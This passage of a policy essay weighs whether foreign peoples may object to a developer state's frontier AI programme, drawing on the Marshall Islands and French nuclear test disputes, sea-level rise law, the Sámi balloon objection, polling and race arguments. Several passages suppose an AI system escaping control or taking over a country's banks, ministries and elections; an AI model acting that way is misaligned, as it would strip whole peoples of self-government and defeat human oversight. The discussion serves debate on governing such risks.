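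A developer state might say that nobody has proved the danger, since in science the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that something exists. Hansson thinks this standard is right for textbooks but often wrong for decisions about safety. He imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. The evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now kill him. He adds that experts are sometimes wrong, and that for everyone else the possibility of such a mistake may be the largest part of the risk. If a foreign laboratory tells Kenyans that its system is safe, they have to consider both the risk it reports and the chance that the report is wrong.

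It doesn't follow that the developer state must prove its programme harmless, since nobody could prove that about a railway, let alone an AI system. Americans also have a claim to decide about their own development, so people who want to restrict it owe them a reason. It is probably fairest to divide the burden of proof. An affected people should first have to describe a credible way in which it could lose its self-government because of the programme, with some evidence that the early steps are possible. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for the early steps only.

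After that, the developer state should have to show that the danger is low. It creates the danger, has the best access to the systems and test results, and can usually delay the next step while it looks for an answer. Altman's standard of strong evidence before building also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But outsiders have to be able to check the evidence. Otherwise, other governments could not tell a programme with a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe from one with a 10 per cent chance, and they would have good reason to prepare for the higher figure.

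## Earlier cases: nuclear tests, rising seas and solar geoengineering

The American government assured Marshall Islanders in the 1950s that its nuclear tests were safe, and the French government told Australians the same about its own tests in the 1970s. Low-lying island states now face rising seas, mostly because of other countries' emissions. In 2021 the Sámi objected to a balloon flight that Harvard researchers had planned as an early step towards a technology for cooling the planet. All four groups complained that outsiders were making decisions about their future.

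### The Marshall Islands petitions

After the Second World War, the United States governed the Marshall Islands as part of a trust territory under United Nations supervision. It moved the inhabitants of Bikini and Enewetak atolls and tested nuclear weapons there. On 1 March 1954 it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the atolls of Rongelap and Utrik, where people suffered burns, nausea and hair loss.

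Seven weeks later, 111 Marshallese sent the UN a complaint, preserved in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). They asked for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests were "absolutely necessary for the eventual well being of all the people of this world" and could not take place elsewhere, they asked for better precautions, safety instruction, medical training and money for lost land and houses.

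The petitioners wrote about life, liberty, happiness and the possession of land, but did not mention self-determination. They took care not to reject American rule, which they called the most agreeable in their memory. But they also explained that land was the very life of their people, and that the question in everyone's mind was "Where next?" They could not answer because the US government would decide.

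American officials drafted a reply, the State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954). They expressed regret, praised the petitioners' moderation and promised precautions, but refused to stop the tests. They wrote that careful study had shown the tests were "required in the interests of general peace and security". They also saw no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health, but many of the Rongelap children later developed thyroid tumours.

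In July the petition came before the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were lawful. The Council rejected India's draft resolution and adopted one from Belgium, France and Britain by 9 votes to 3, with the United States, Australia and New Zealand in the majority. Gerig recorded the votes for a State Department colleague in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

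The Marshallese petitioned again in March 1956, shortly before a new series of tests. They reported that the people of Rongelap had excellent medical care but still could not go home, and that the owners of Bikini and Enewetak had received neither their land nor compensation for it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (1956) contains a draft of the American answer. The draft quotes the petitioners' own condition and states that the tests met it. It adds that President Eisenhower had made the decision himself and that the United States had a responsibility to "all the peoples of the free world".

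India's representative, V. K. Krishna Menon, objected that trust territories belonged to no particular country and that nobody should test nuclear weapons in them. The Soviet Union, Burma and Syria supported him, but the Council let the tests go ahead.

The Marshallese got a hearing, which led the United States to promise radiation monitors on 16 islands, evacuation plans and faster settlement of the land claims. But the United States remained the only judge of whether the tests were necessary, so the petitioners lost most of their case by reasonably conceding that necessary tests could go ahead. An affected people that accepted frontier AI on condition that it benefited humanity would face the same problem.

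The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, the last in 1958. The islands later became a self-governing state, though many people from Bikini and Rongelap still live elsewhere.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

The governments of Australia and New Zealand were less accommodating when France began testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific in 1966. The main site was Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973 both countries took France to the International Court of Justice.

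In its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973), filed with the International Court of Justice, Australia argued that fallout on its territory from French nuclear tests violated its sovereignty and impaired its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". Australia did not call this self-determination, and a right to control what happens on a territory belongs to a state. But its complaint was that France had made a decision that was Australia's to make. Australia also argued that fear of testing injured people even if nobody could trace a particular illness to the tests.

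France defended the tests as necessary for its security. In a 1972 paper, its embassy in Canberra said that only countries with nuclear weapons could meet every possible threat to their independence. France wanted these weapons to deter an attack and to be consulted about world affairs and "of course her own future". Each government was therefore claiming a right to decide its own country's future, which makes this dispute the closest earlier parallel to the symmetry argument.

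The two sides also disagreed about the size of the danger. Australia calculated that French tests had produced about three-quarters of the long-lived fission products then in the southern hemisphere's atmosphere. France maintained that the amount reaching Australia was negligible. It let three Australian scientists visit its test centre, but in talks in April 1973 it would not say when the next explosions would happen or how large they would be.

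France had a fair point about Australia's inconsistency. In 1963 it asked why Australians were protesting against French tests that had not yet happened, when Australia had agreed only the year before to let the United States test at Christmas Island. Australia had also let Britain test nuclear weapons at Maralinga in the 1950s, on the land of Aboriginal people who had no say. This record weakened Australia's standing to complain but did not reduce the danger from French fallout.

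In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), the International Court of Justice ordered France, by 8 votes to 6, to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not attend the hearings. Australia then reported two more series of tests, in 1973 and 1974, and more fallout.

In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last, because France was ready to test underground. That December, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these public statements legally bound France. Australia had asked the Court to declare atmospheric tests unlawful and to stop them, but the majority treated the declaration it requested as a means of ending the tests. Since France had now promised to end them, the judges decided by 9 votes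 to 6 that Australia's claim "no longer has any object". They never ruled on whether France had been entitled to expose Australians to fallout without their agreement.

Some judges did address the conflict between the two countries' rights. Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who opposed the 1973 order, accepted that Australia could invoke its sovereignty to prevent pollution from abroad. But France was claiming sovereignty over its own territory, and he asked how the law could take that away merely because Australia objected. Judge Forster went further in 1974 and wrote of France's "absolute sovereignty" in national defence. On that view, the state creating the danger would win every such conflict if it called its programme defence, as a developer state easily could.

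Judge Gros raised a different objection. For ten years, he pointed out, Australia's notes to France had expressed regret and concern but never called the tests unlawful, and Australia changed its position only after an election. He thought Australia should remain bound by its earlier conduct. If other judges agreed, governments that now describe foreign AI programmes as merely worrying might find it harder to claim later that the programmes infringe a right.

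The people of French Polynesia lived closest to the explosions, but they could not bring a case before the Court because they were under French rule and only states can do so. Underground testing moved the danger away from Australia but left it in the Polynesians' atolls. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court rejected the attempt because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Kelly reported for Reuters that France called the decision a victory for common sense.

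### Rising seas

Nuclear tests made some islands uninhabitable, and rising seas could do the same to entire countries. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It noted in paragraph 357 that higher seas could force people to move and could affect a state's territorial integrity and its control of natural resources. Both principles are closely connected with self-determination, so the Court concluded that "sea level rise is not without consequences for the exercise of this right".

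This extended self-determination beyond decolonisation and occupation, though the judges discussed it only briefly. The lawyer Dave-Inder Comar explains in Völkerrechtsblog that they did not list self-determination among the most directly relevant law or mention it in their formal conclusions. They recognised that rising seas can damage the right, but in paragraph 357 they did not identify anyone who infringes it.

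Julia Sebutinde, the Court's vice-president, wanted the formal conclusions to include a duty on all states to take all necessary measures to protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable states, but her colleagues did not adopt it. Such a duty could help an affected people challenge a developer state, because it would require prevention.

Judge Peter Tomka thought the Court should have been more cautious. In his view, self-determination and statehood are "heavily tied to territory", and a state whose land disappeared would tend to disappear in law as well. He accepted that more and more governments believe a state could survive without land, but he did not think they had yet said so firmly enough to create a rule of customary law.

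The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, was more favourable to the island states. It completed a six-year study of sea-level rise in 2025. Its study group concluded that self-determination supports the continued existence of a state threatened by rising seas, and that a people must consent before it loses its statehood. It also found that respecting the right requires good-faith consultation about alternatives that would preserve a people's identity and legal personality.

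These conclusions would help Tuvaluans keep their state, but they barely cover the emissions that endanger it. The required consent concerns Tuvalu's legal status once the damage is under way. If an AI system destroyed Kenya's institutions, a similar rule would oblige other governments to keep recognising Kenya as a state, but Kenyans would still have lost the ability to run it.

In *Territory Lost*, the philosophers Dietrich and Wündisch (2015) argue that the states that caused the damage owe land. They distinguish a person's ownership of land from a people's territorial right, which is its authority to make and enforce laws in a place. With enough money, a family that loses its farm to the sea can buy another, but a people can't buy a new territory, because no vacant territory remains and states no longer treat their territory as something to sell.

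Dietrich and Wündisch compare the islanders to citizens who could not vote because negligent officials failed to provide ballot boxes. Paying these citizens would miss the purpose of the right to vote, so the state should give them another chance to vote. Emitters should likewise give a people that has lost its territory another place to govern. Dietrich and Wündisch hold states responsible only for excessive emissions since 1990, when governments could no longer plead ignorance, and they exempt emissions that people need for subsistence.

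Critics can object that even a state that launches a war of aggression does not usually have to cede territory to its victims. Dietrich and Wündisch answer that those victims can govern themselves again once the invaders leave, whereas the islanders have permanently lost the place where they could do so. The remedy depends on what the people lost, even if the aggressor behaved much worse than the emitter.

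Dietrich and Wündisch acknowledge that any territory suitable for the proposal would probably have inhabitants already, so compensating one people could take away part of another's territory. Existing arrangements offer much less. Under a treaty signed in 2023, Australia lets a limited number of Tuvaluans settle there each year and recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state despite rising seas. In exchange for protection, Tuvalu accepted a limit on its independence, since it needs Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other countries.

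### The Harvard balloon

Some scientists want to study solar geoengineering, which aims to slow global warming by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way, so the basic mechanism is familiar, but the effects on regional rainfall are much harder to predict. Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous, because the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly.

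Harvard researchers planned to launch a balloon in June 2021 from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, in the Sámi homeland in northern Sweden. This flight would only have tested their equipment. They hoped to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust on a later flight and measure how it behaved.

The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee in February 2021. They complained that the researchers had arranged the flight without consulting the Sámi or the Swedish government, and that the committee had no member from Sweden. They also opposed the technology, which they thought could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. At the end of March the committee advised the researchers to wait until they had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation,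 which runs Esrange, cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

The Saami Council objected to the test flight because it was worried about where the research would lead, although the flight itself would hardly have endangered anyone. Nobody could confine the effects of full-scale solar geoengineering to one country, and each successful experiment would make its use more likely. Frontier AI presents the same problem, since a training run may be harmless in itself but bring its developer closer to a system that could harm everyone.

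The Sámi had two advantages that most affected peoples lack. First, as an Indigenous people, they could appeal to free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement given without pressure, before the act, and with knowledge of its effects. This standard is easiest to apply to projects on a people's own land, as this one was. Second, they could put pressure on the Swedish company that controlled the launch site, whereas Kenyans have no comparable influence over a data centre in Texas.

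Even so, the Sámi stopped only one project. In 2022 a small American company released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. Stopping research can also harm other peoples. Tuvaluans might reasonably want to know whether solar geoengineering could save their islands, and the Saami Council had no more authority to decide for them than Harvard did.

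### Comparison with frontier AI

| | Pacific nuclear tests | Sea-level rise | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes: radioactive fallout | Yes: warming oceans and melting ice | Broadly, but regional effects are uncertain | Some early steps observed; the rest is conjecture |
| Probability | Fallout certain; harm to distant peoples disputed | Further rise nearly certain; its extent depends on emissions | Negligible danger from the test flight; unknown for full use | Expert estimates of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold |
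| Identifiable source | One government in each case | Many emitters over many decades | One university team for the test | A few companies and states for an escape; many for gradual change |
| Territorial effect | Evacuated atolls; fallout on Australia | Loss of part or all of a country's land | Launch from the Sámi homeland; full use would alter climates everywhere | Possible but not necessary |
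| Consent sought | No | No | Not before the objection | Not from affected peoples |
| Remedy | Precautions, compensation and a French promise to end atmospheric tests | Continued statehood; perhaps new territory | Cancellation | None for extinction; uncertain for lesser losses |

An affected people can draw some support from these disputes. Australia and the Saami Council both held that exposing people to a danger without their agreement is a wrong, and they did so without waiting for proof that anyone had fallen ill. The Court granted Australia provisional protection while it considered the case, but it never upheld Australia's claim, so the 1974 judgment is not a precedent for either side.

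It also mattered that France could keep developing its weapons without spreading fallout over Australia, by testing underground. The equivalent for AI would be a way to develop frontier systems without exposing other peoples to accidents. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches suggest that no company can yet promise this. Containment would also not protect other peoples from deliberate use of these systems, just as underground testing did not protect anyone from a French nuclear attack.

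The comparison is weaker when a people keeps its land. The Marshallese lost atolls, Australia complained about fallout on its soil, and the Court's reasoning in paragraph 357 depended on territory and resources. A hostile AI system could control Kenya's banks, ministries and elections without moving a border or damaging a field. If self-determination is tied to territory as closely as Tomka thinks, lawyers will struggle to fit this loss into the existing cases.

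Dietrich and Wündisch give a reason to include it anyway. They value territory because a people needs it to govern itself, so anything else that permanently removed the ability to govern should matter for the same reason. In a related argument, Comar suggests that Indigenous peoples in the Arctic are arguably being "displaced" from the cold conditions their cultural life depends on, even when they stay where they are. That would let a people claim the loss of its way of life without having lost land, but it is one lawyer's argument and goes well beyond the Court's opinion.

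A greater difficulty is that nobody can measure the danger from an AI system that has not yet escaped or not yet been built. Australia wanted to prevent future tests, but it could cite years of measured fallout from earlier ones, and Tuvaluans can measure the height of the sea. Only the objectors to the Harvard flight acted before there was anything to measure, and they succeeded through a committee's advice and a company's decision, without any ruling on their rights.

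The remedies available in these earlier cases would not help much after the worst outcomes of AI. France could stop its atmospheric tests, and emitters might conceivably find land for Tuvaluans, but nobody could restore self-government if every people lost it at once.

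## What a people's right adds to individual rights, and who speaks for a people

A critic can object that the symmetry argument doesn't need to mention peoples. If frontier AI killed everyone on Earth, every people would lose its self-government, but hardly anyone would describe the event that way. Each person's right to life seems to explain the wrong completely. Nobody may gamble with other people's lives, and adding that the victims were also Kenyans or Tuvaluans only raises the problem of deciding what a people is and who speaks for it.

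### The case from the right to life

The redundancy objection is strongest if individuals abroad already have a legal claim against the developer state. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that these individuals do have one. They base this on the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, which forbids states to take life arbitrarily, and hold that customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the treaty. Killing is arbitrary if, among other things, the harm is out of proportion to the aim. They think no aim, including medical research and national defence, could justify losing control of AI and causing human extinction.

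Private companies build most frontier AI, and human rights law does not bind them directly. But states must also protect people from threats the state did not create, so a developer state could not excuse itself by saying that a company had trained the system. The threat need not come from a human being, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. For dangerous activities, the court expects governments to regulate "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision".

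Druzin and colleagues also argue that this duty applies without proof of danger. They cite the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can breach the right to life even if nobody dies. On this reading, a programme could infringe that right for Kenyans even if it ended safely.

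To extend the duty to people abroad, Druzin and colleagues cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which advised in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the activity that caused it began inside. The Court was discussing environmental damage, but Druzin and colleagues think the principle clearly applies to any threat to life, including AI.

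The weakest step in the argument is extending a state's human rights obligations to people in other countries. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 foreign governments over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not protect people outside its territory, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Neither country lets individuals complain about it to the Human Rights Committee. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it already has bodies that can hear complaints, but a Kenyan worried about an American or Chinese AI programme would struggle to find one that could hear theirs.

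One case they cite also suggests that the right to life may not be enough. Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had done too little to protect them from rising seas. In 2022, most members of the Committee found no violation of the right to life, because the threats were expected within 10 to 15 years and Australia still had time to act. The islanders won on other grounds, including their right as a minority to enjoy their own culture.

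### What the collective right adds

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a group has a right when its members' interest in a shared good justifies a duty that no single member's interest could justify. By this test, the redundancy objection succeeds when the outcome is extinction. One person's interest in staying alive is enough to forbid killing her, so nobody needs a group right to condemn a programme that might cause extinction.

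One Kenyan's interest in Kenya's self-government could hardly oblige the American government to change its AI policy, but the same interest shared by more than fifty million people might. The collective right therefore matters most in futures where everyone survives but a people no longer runs its own affairs.

Individual rights do not fully cover those futures, although a critic could point out that the 1966 covenant gives every citizen the right to vote and take part in public affairs. In Hawaii, for example, American settlers helped overthrow the monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Congress apologised in 1993 for the American part in the overthrow. Native Hawaiians can now vote for members of Congress and for president like other Americans, but many still object that their nation lost its independence without their agreement. Their complaint makes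 sense even though each of them has a vote, because they are a small part of the electorate that now decides. A foreign power could likewise use AI to absorb a country and give everyone in it full civil rights, and it would be hard to name an individual right that it had taken away.

The collective right also gives a people standing to consent or refuse. If every individual had to agree to a risk, one person could stop any programme that imposed one. A people can decide by a procedure that its members accept even when they lose the vote, and a developer state then has somebody to ask. But a people's consent cannot replace its members' rights. The Kenyan parliament could not make killing a Kenyan acceptable by voting for it, so it could not simply waive a citizen's claim against a serious risk of death either. A people's standing is mostly moral rather than legal, since the peoples of East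 Timor and French Polynesia could not bring their own cases to the International Court of Justice.

We may not need a collective right to explain why one citizen's consent does not bind a nation. If I agree to an operation, the surgeon may not operate on you, and we can explain this without mentioning peoples. The collective right adds something when everybody agrees separately. If every homeowner in a Vermont town sold to Canadians, the town would still be in the United States, because the owners could sell their houses but not the country's authority over the town. Similarly, millions of people might buy foreign AI services and leave their society dependent on them without anyone having decided that it should be. But a parliament that saw this happening and could have stopped it has arguably made a decision, so the argument applies only to a people that had no real chance to decide.

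### When the government agrees

A government that controls its territory, elected or not, can normally make treaties for its state. This rule keeps treaties in force through coups and revolutions, but it doesn't settle whether the government speaks for the people who hold the right to self-determination.

Governments may welcome the programme. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a billion-dollar investment in Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy, with the Kenyan government's support. If such a site later ran frontier systems, Kenya's agreement to host the computers would not amount to consent to the dangers of whatever ran on them. But its government would find it awkward to complain, as Australia did when France reminded it of the British and American nuclear tests it had allowed. Hosting does have one advantage for an affected people, because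 their government can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory.

The Emirates themselves are a harder case. In 2025 their government agreed with the United States to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hereditary rulers made that decision. A referendum of citizens would be more democratic, but it would leave out most residents, since nearly nine in ten are foreigners.

Even an elected government has a limited mandate. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people gave that power only to the legislature. By the same reasoning, a government may accept ordinary risks for its people, such as those of a new power station, but has doubtful authority to accept a serious risk that its people will never govern themselves again. The next parliament could not reverse that decision.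 The same limit applies to the developer state's own government.

Peoples without a state may have representatives whom nobody is obliged to hear. The Sámi elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. The 2007 UN declaration on Indigenous peoples says that these peoples may take part in decisions affecting their rights through representatives they choose themselves. But if Sweden supported an AI programme at the United Nations and its Sámi Parliament opposed it, only Sweden would have a vote.

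The General Assembly has made exceptions for liberation movements. In 1974 it invited the Palestine Liberation Organization to take part in its work as an observer, and in 1976 it recognised SWAPO as the "sole and authentic representative" of the Namibian people. That gave Namibians a voice while South Africa occupied their country, but it sidelined those who supported other parties. To extend similar recognition to every people that AI might affect, governments would have to decide which groups are peoples, a question they have avoided for eighty years.

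### What a refusal would consist of

A people could refuse a programme through a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a decision by an elected Indigenous body. The refusal would have to identify what the people rejects, such as training systems above a given level of capability before outsiders have checked the safety evidence. It should also come before the act and say plainly that the people does not accept the risk. Judge Gros held it against Australia that its early notes to France had expressed only concern.

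Palau, a Pacific country that the United States administered after the Second World War, came close to this model. Its first constitution, which voters approved in 1979, barred nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters agreed to them in a referendum. The United States wanted an agreement on Palau's future that would let nuclear-armed ships visit. A majority voted for the agreement repeatedly during the 1980s, but never the required three-quarters. In 1992 Palauans lowered the requirement to a simple majority, and the agreement passed the following year.

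Palau's refusal was clear, and it rested on a rule that the people had made before the dispute began. It also shows how a stronger party can outlast a refusal. Palau depended heavily on American money, and its voters needed to approve the agreement only once, however many times they had refused it. Defenders of the agreement could answer that most voters had wanted it from the start and a minority had blocked them. Both descriptions are fair, which suggests that whether a people has refused depends partly on the majority its constitution requires.

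Most affected peoples have not said whether they accept frontier AI. A developer state cannot treat their silence as consent, but it is not a refusal either. Citizens can press their government to take a position. *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, a British petition by Woolley, asks the government to seek a worldwide agreement against developing superintelligence. If Parliament adopted that position, Britain would be much closer to a refusal than it is with a petition alone.

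### What publics say they want

Opinion surveys are one way to check whether governments represent their peoples on AI. The widest comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries, surveyed between January and April 2025, and separate American samples of 3,605 and 5,023.

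Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. The median across the 25 countries was 34 per cent more concerned than excited, 16 per cent more excited than concerned and 42 per cent equally both. It also asked how much people trusted various governments "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". A median of 55 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The medians conceal large differences:

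| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | More concerned than excited | Trusted own country | Trusted the US | Trusted China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3% | 49% | 65% | 30% | 15% |
| Germany | 4% | 29% | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| India | 35% | 19% | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Kenya | 49% | 31% | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Mexico | 27% | 35% | 50% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 24% | 46% | 79% | 79% |

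Kenyans and Nigerians trusted both developer states more than their own governments. But nearly half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, and Poushter and colleagues find that people generally trust a country to regulate AI if they already like that country. The Kenyan figure may therefore reflect the reputation of the United States more than its AI policy, which would make it weak evidence that Africans are content to leave AI to Washington.

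In a newer survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and had them choose one from each pair. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either national or international level. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to be statistically reliable.

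Among the two leading developer states, the Chinese preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation. This is roughly what one would expect from the symmetry argument, since people outside the developer states have the most to gain from a say in those states' decisions. The preference was modest, however, and the questions did not mention superintelligence.

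YouGov, a British polling company, asked a more direct question about speed in surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries, mostly in late 2025. Respondents chose between effective regulation "even if this slows down the development of AI" and free development with less regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues report majorities for regulation in every country, from 55 per cent in Romania to 78 per cent in Britain. Fear of extinction does not seem to explain these majorities. When YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, an average of 13 per cent chose robots or AI, one point below the share who chose the bees dying out. Concern may have grown since. GZERO Media (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns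 for the next five years.

Britain has the clearest polling on superintelligence outside the United States. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73 per cent favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned the poll from YouGov. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60 per cent of 2,344 British adults supported banning "smarter-than-human" models, and that 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

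### Why a poll is not consent

None of these surveys asked people whether they accepted a risk to their own society from an AI programme in another country. Someone can want strict rules on AI at work and have no opinion about a training run in Texas. Respondents answer alone, in a few seconds, without hearing opposing arguments. Consent requires some knowledge of what one is agreeing to, a condition included in the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Many of Pew's respondents knew little or nothing about AI.

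Public opinion also changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025. A government can revise a law on workplace AI when opinion changes, but it could not take back its people's agreement to a risk after a catastrophe.

National samples can't show what a small people within a larger state thinks. A poll of 1,000 Swedes would include perhaps two to four Sámi, and none of these surveys covered Tuvalu. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a public statement with the same problem. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but they do not say which public. Americans could strongly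 support building it while people almost everywhere else oppose it.

Surveys are better for checking a government's claims about its people. If British ministers told Washington that their voters wanted AI developed as fast as possible, YouGov's 78 per cent would be good evidence against them. But Washington could not learn from that figure which risks Britons would accept, or on what terms.

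## The developer state's claim weighed against the affected peoples' claim

A government that knew most foreigners opposed its AI programme might still think its own people had the stronger claim. It could argue that choosing an economy is at the core of self-determination, that a foreign veto would let outsiders decide its people's future, that stopping alone would leave the country at a rival's mercy, and that everybody else stands to gain from the programme.

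### Choosing an economy

Since 1960, the UN's statement of the right to self-determination has included the free pursuit of economic, social and cultural development. A people that could not choose its own technology would have little of that freedom. Colonial powers knew this. Britain's Iron Act of 1750, for example, barred American colonists from building new steel furnaces so that they would keep buying finished metal goods from British manufacturers.

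A foreign ban on frontier AI could do much more damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to turn capital into labour, because a large enough collection of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce. A country's wealth might then depend more on its chips than on its population size. If so, Americans who agreed to do without frontier AI could be giving up their place in the world economy.

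This argument covers an AI economy, but not every AI system. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. Americans who gave up such a project could still automate their factories and decide whether to allow AI tutors in schools. In practice the two are harder to separate, because the same general-purpose model may write software for a bank and help its developers design a more dangerous successor. A developer state that cites the bank's needs to justify building the next model should at least be able to explain why the bank needs it.

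It is also doubtful that the American people would make the choice. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to exclude the public because it would be fast and secret. Whoever controlled the resulting system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A programme that Americans had never debated, and that might end their democracy, would be a poor example of their self-determination.

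### Foreign vetoes

Giving every affected people a veto would let outsiders settle part of Americans' future, and not all of them would be motivated by fears for their survival, as Tuvaluans might be. The Chinese are also an affected people, so China's government could use a veto to hold back American AI until its own companies caught up, and give safety as the reason. Even vetoes made in good faith could block almost anything, as Hansson's example of driving shows. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers the present risks from AI unacceptable, but even he does not ask for a veto for every person.

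The risk of giving Beijing an advantage is a good argument against giving vetoes to single governments, but a weak one against limits in general, because a rule that bound American and Chinese programmes equally would not create that advantage.

Refusing someone one option is also different from planning their life. Neighbours who stop a man from storing explosives in a block of flats leave him free to choose where he works and whom he marries, whereas an explosion could kill them or destroy their homes. The comparison would fail if outsiders could keep forbidding options until only the future they preferred was left. Any limit therefore has to apply to a specific danger and last only as long as that danger exists.

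### The rival's programme

A state that stops developing AI while others continue may lose its own self-determination. Hendrycks and colleagues describe states as competing out of fear rather than ambition, because no higher authority would protect them. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. A smaller advance, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure, could also be enough to overwhelm it. A developer state can therefore present its programme as a defence of its own self-determination, and perhaps that of other peoples. Many Taiwanese, for example, would presumably prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one.

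A state that stopped alone might not make anyone else safer either. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would respect a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could drive the work underground or shift it to less scrupulous developers.

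Katzke and Futerman illustrate the argument with a hypothetical case. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it first, and the US government regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because that carries the smaller risk.

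Kenyans would reach a different conclusion from the same probabilities if they considered domination by any foreign power as bad as an AI system that nobody controls. If the United States went ahead, they would lose in every case, with a 10 per cent chance of losing to an uncontrolled system and a 90 per cent chance of losing to an American one. If it held back, their chance of losing would be only 20 per cent. Kenyans who trusted Washington with overwhelming power would agree with its decision to go ahead. In Pew's survey, Kenyans trusted the United States and China about equally to regulate AI, but letting a country regulate AI takes much less trust than letting it hold overwhelming power.

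Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that winning an AI race would not protect even the winner. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they maintain that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. They therefore call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that leaders who understood this would sign a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They suspect that people who expect states to cheat are imagining a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and they admit that some state might be reckless enough to take those odds. Their argument therefore works only if leaders believe that disaster is close to certain, but the median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey put the chance at 5 per cent.

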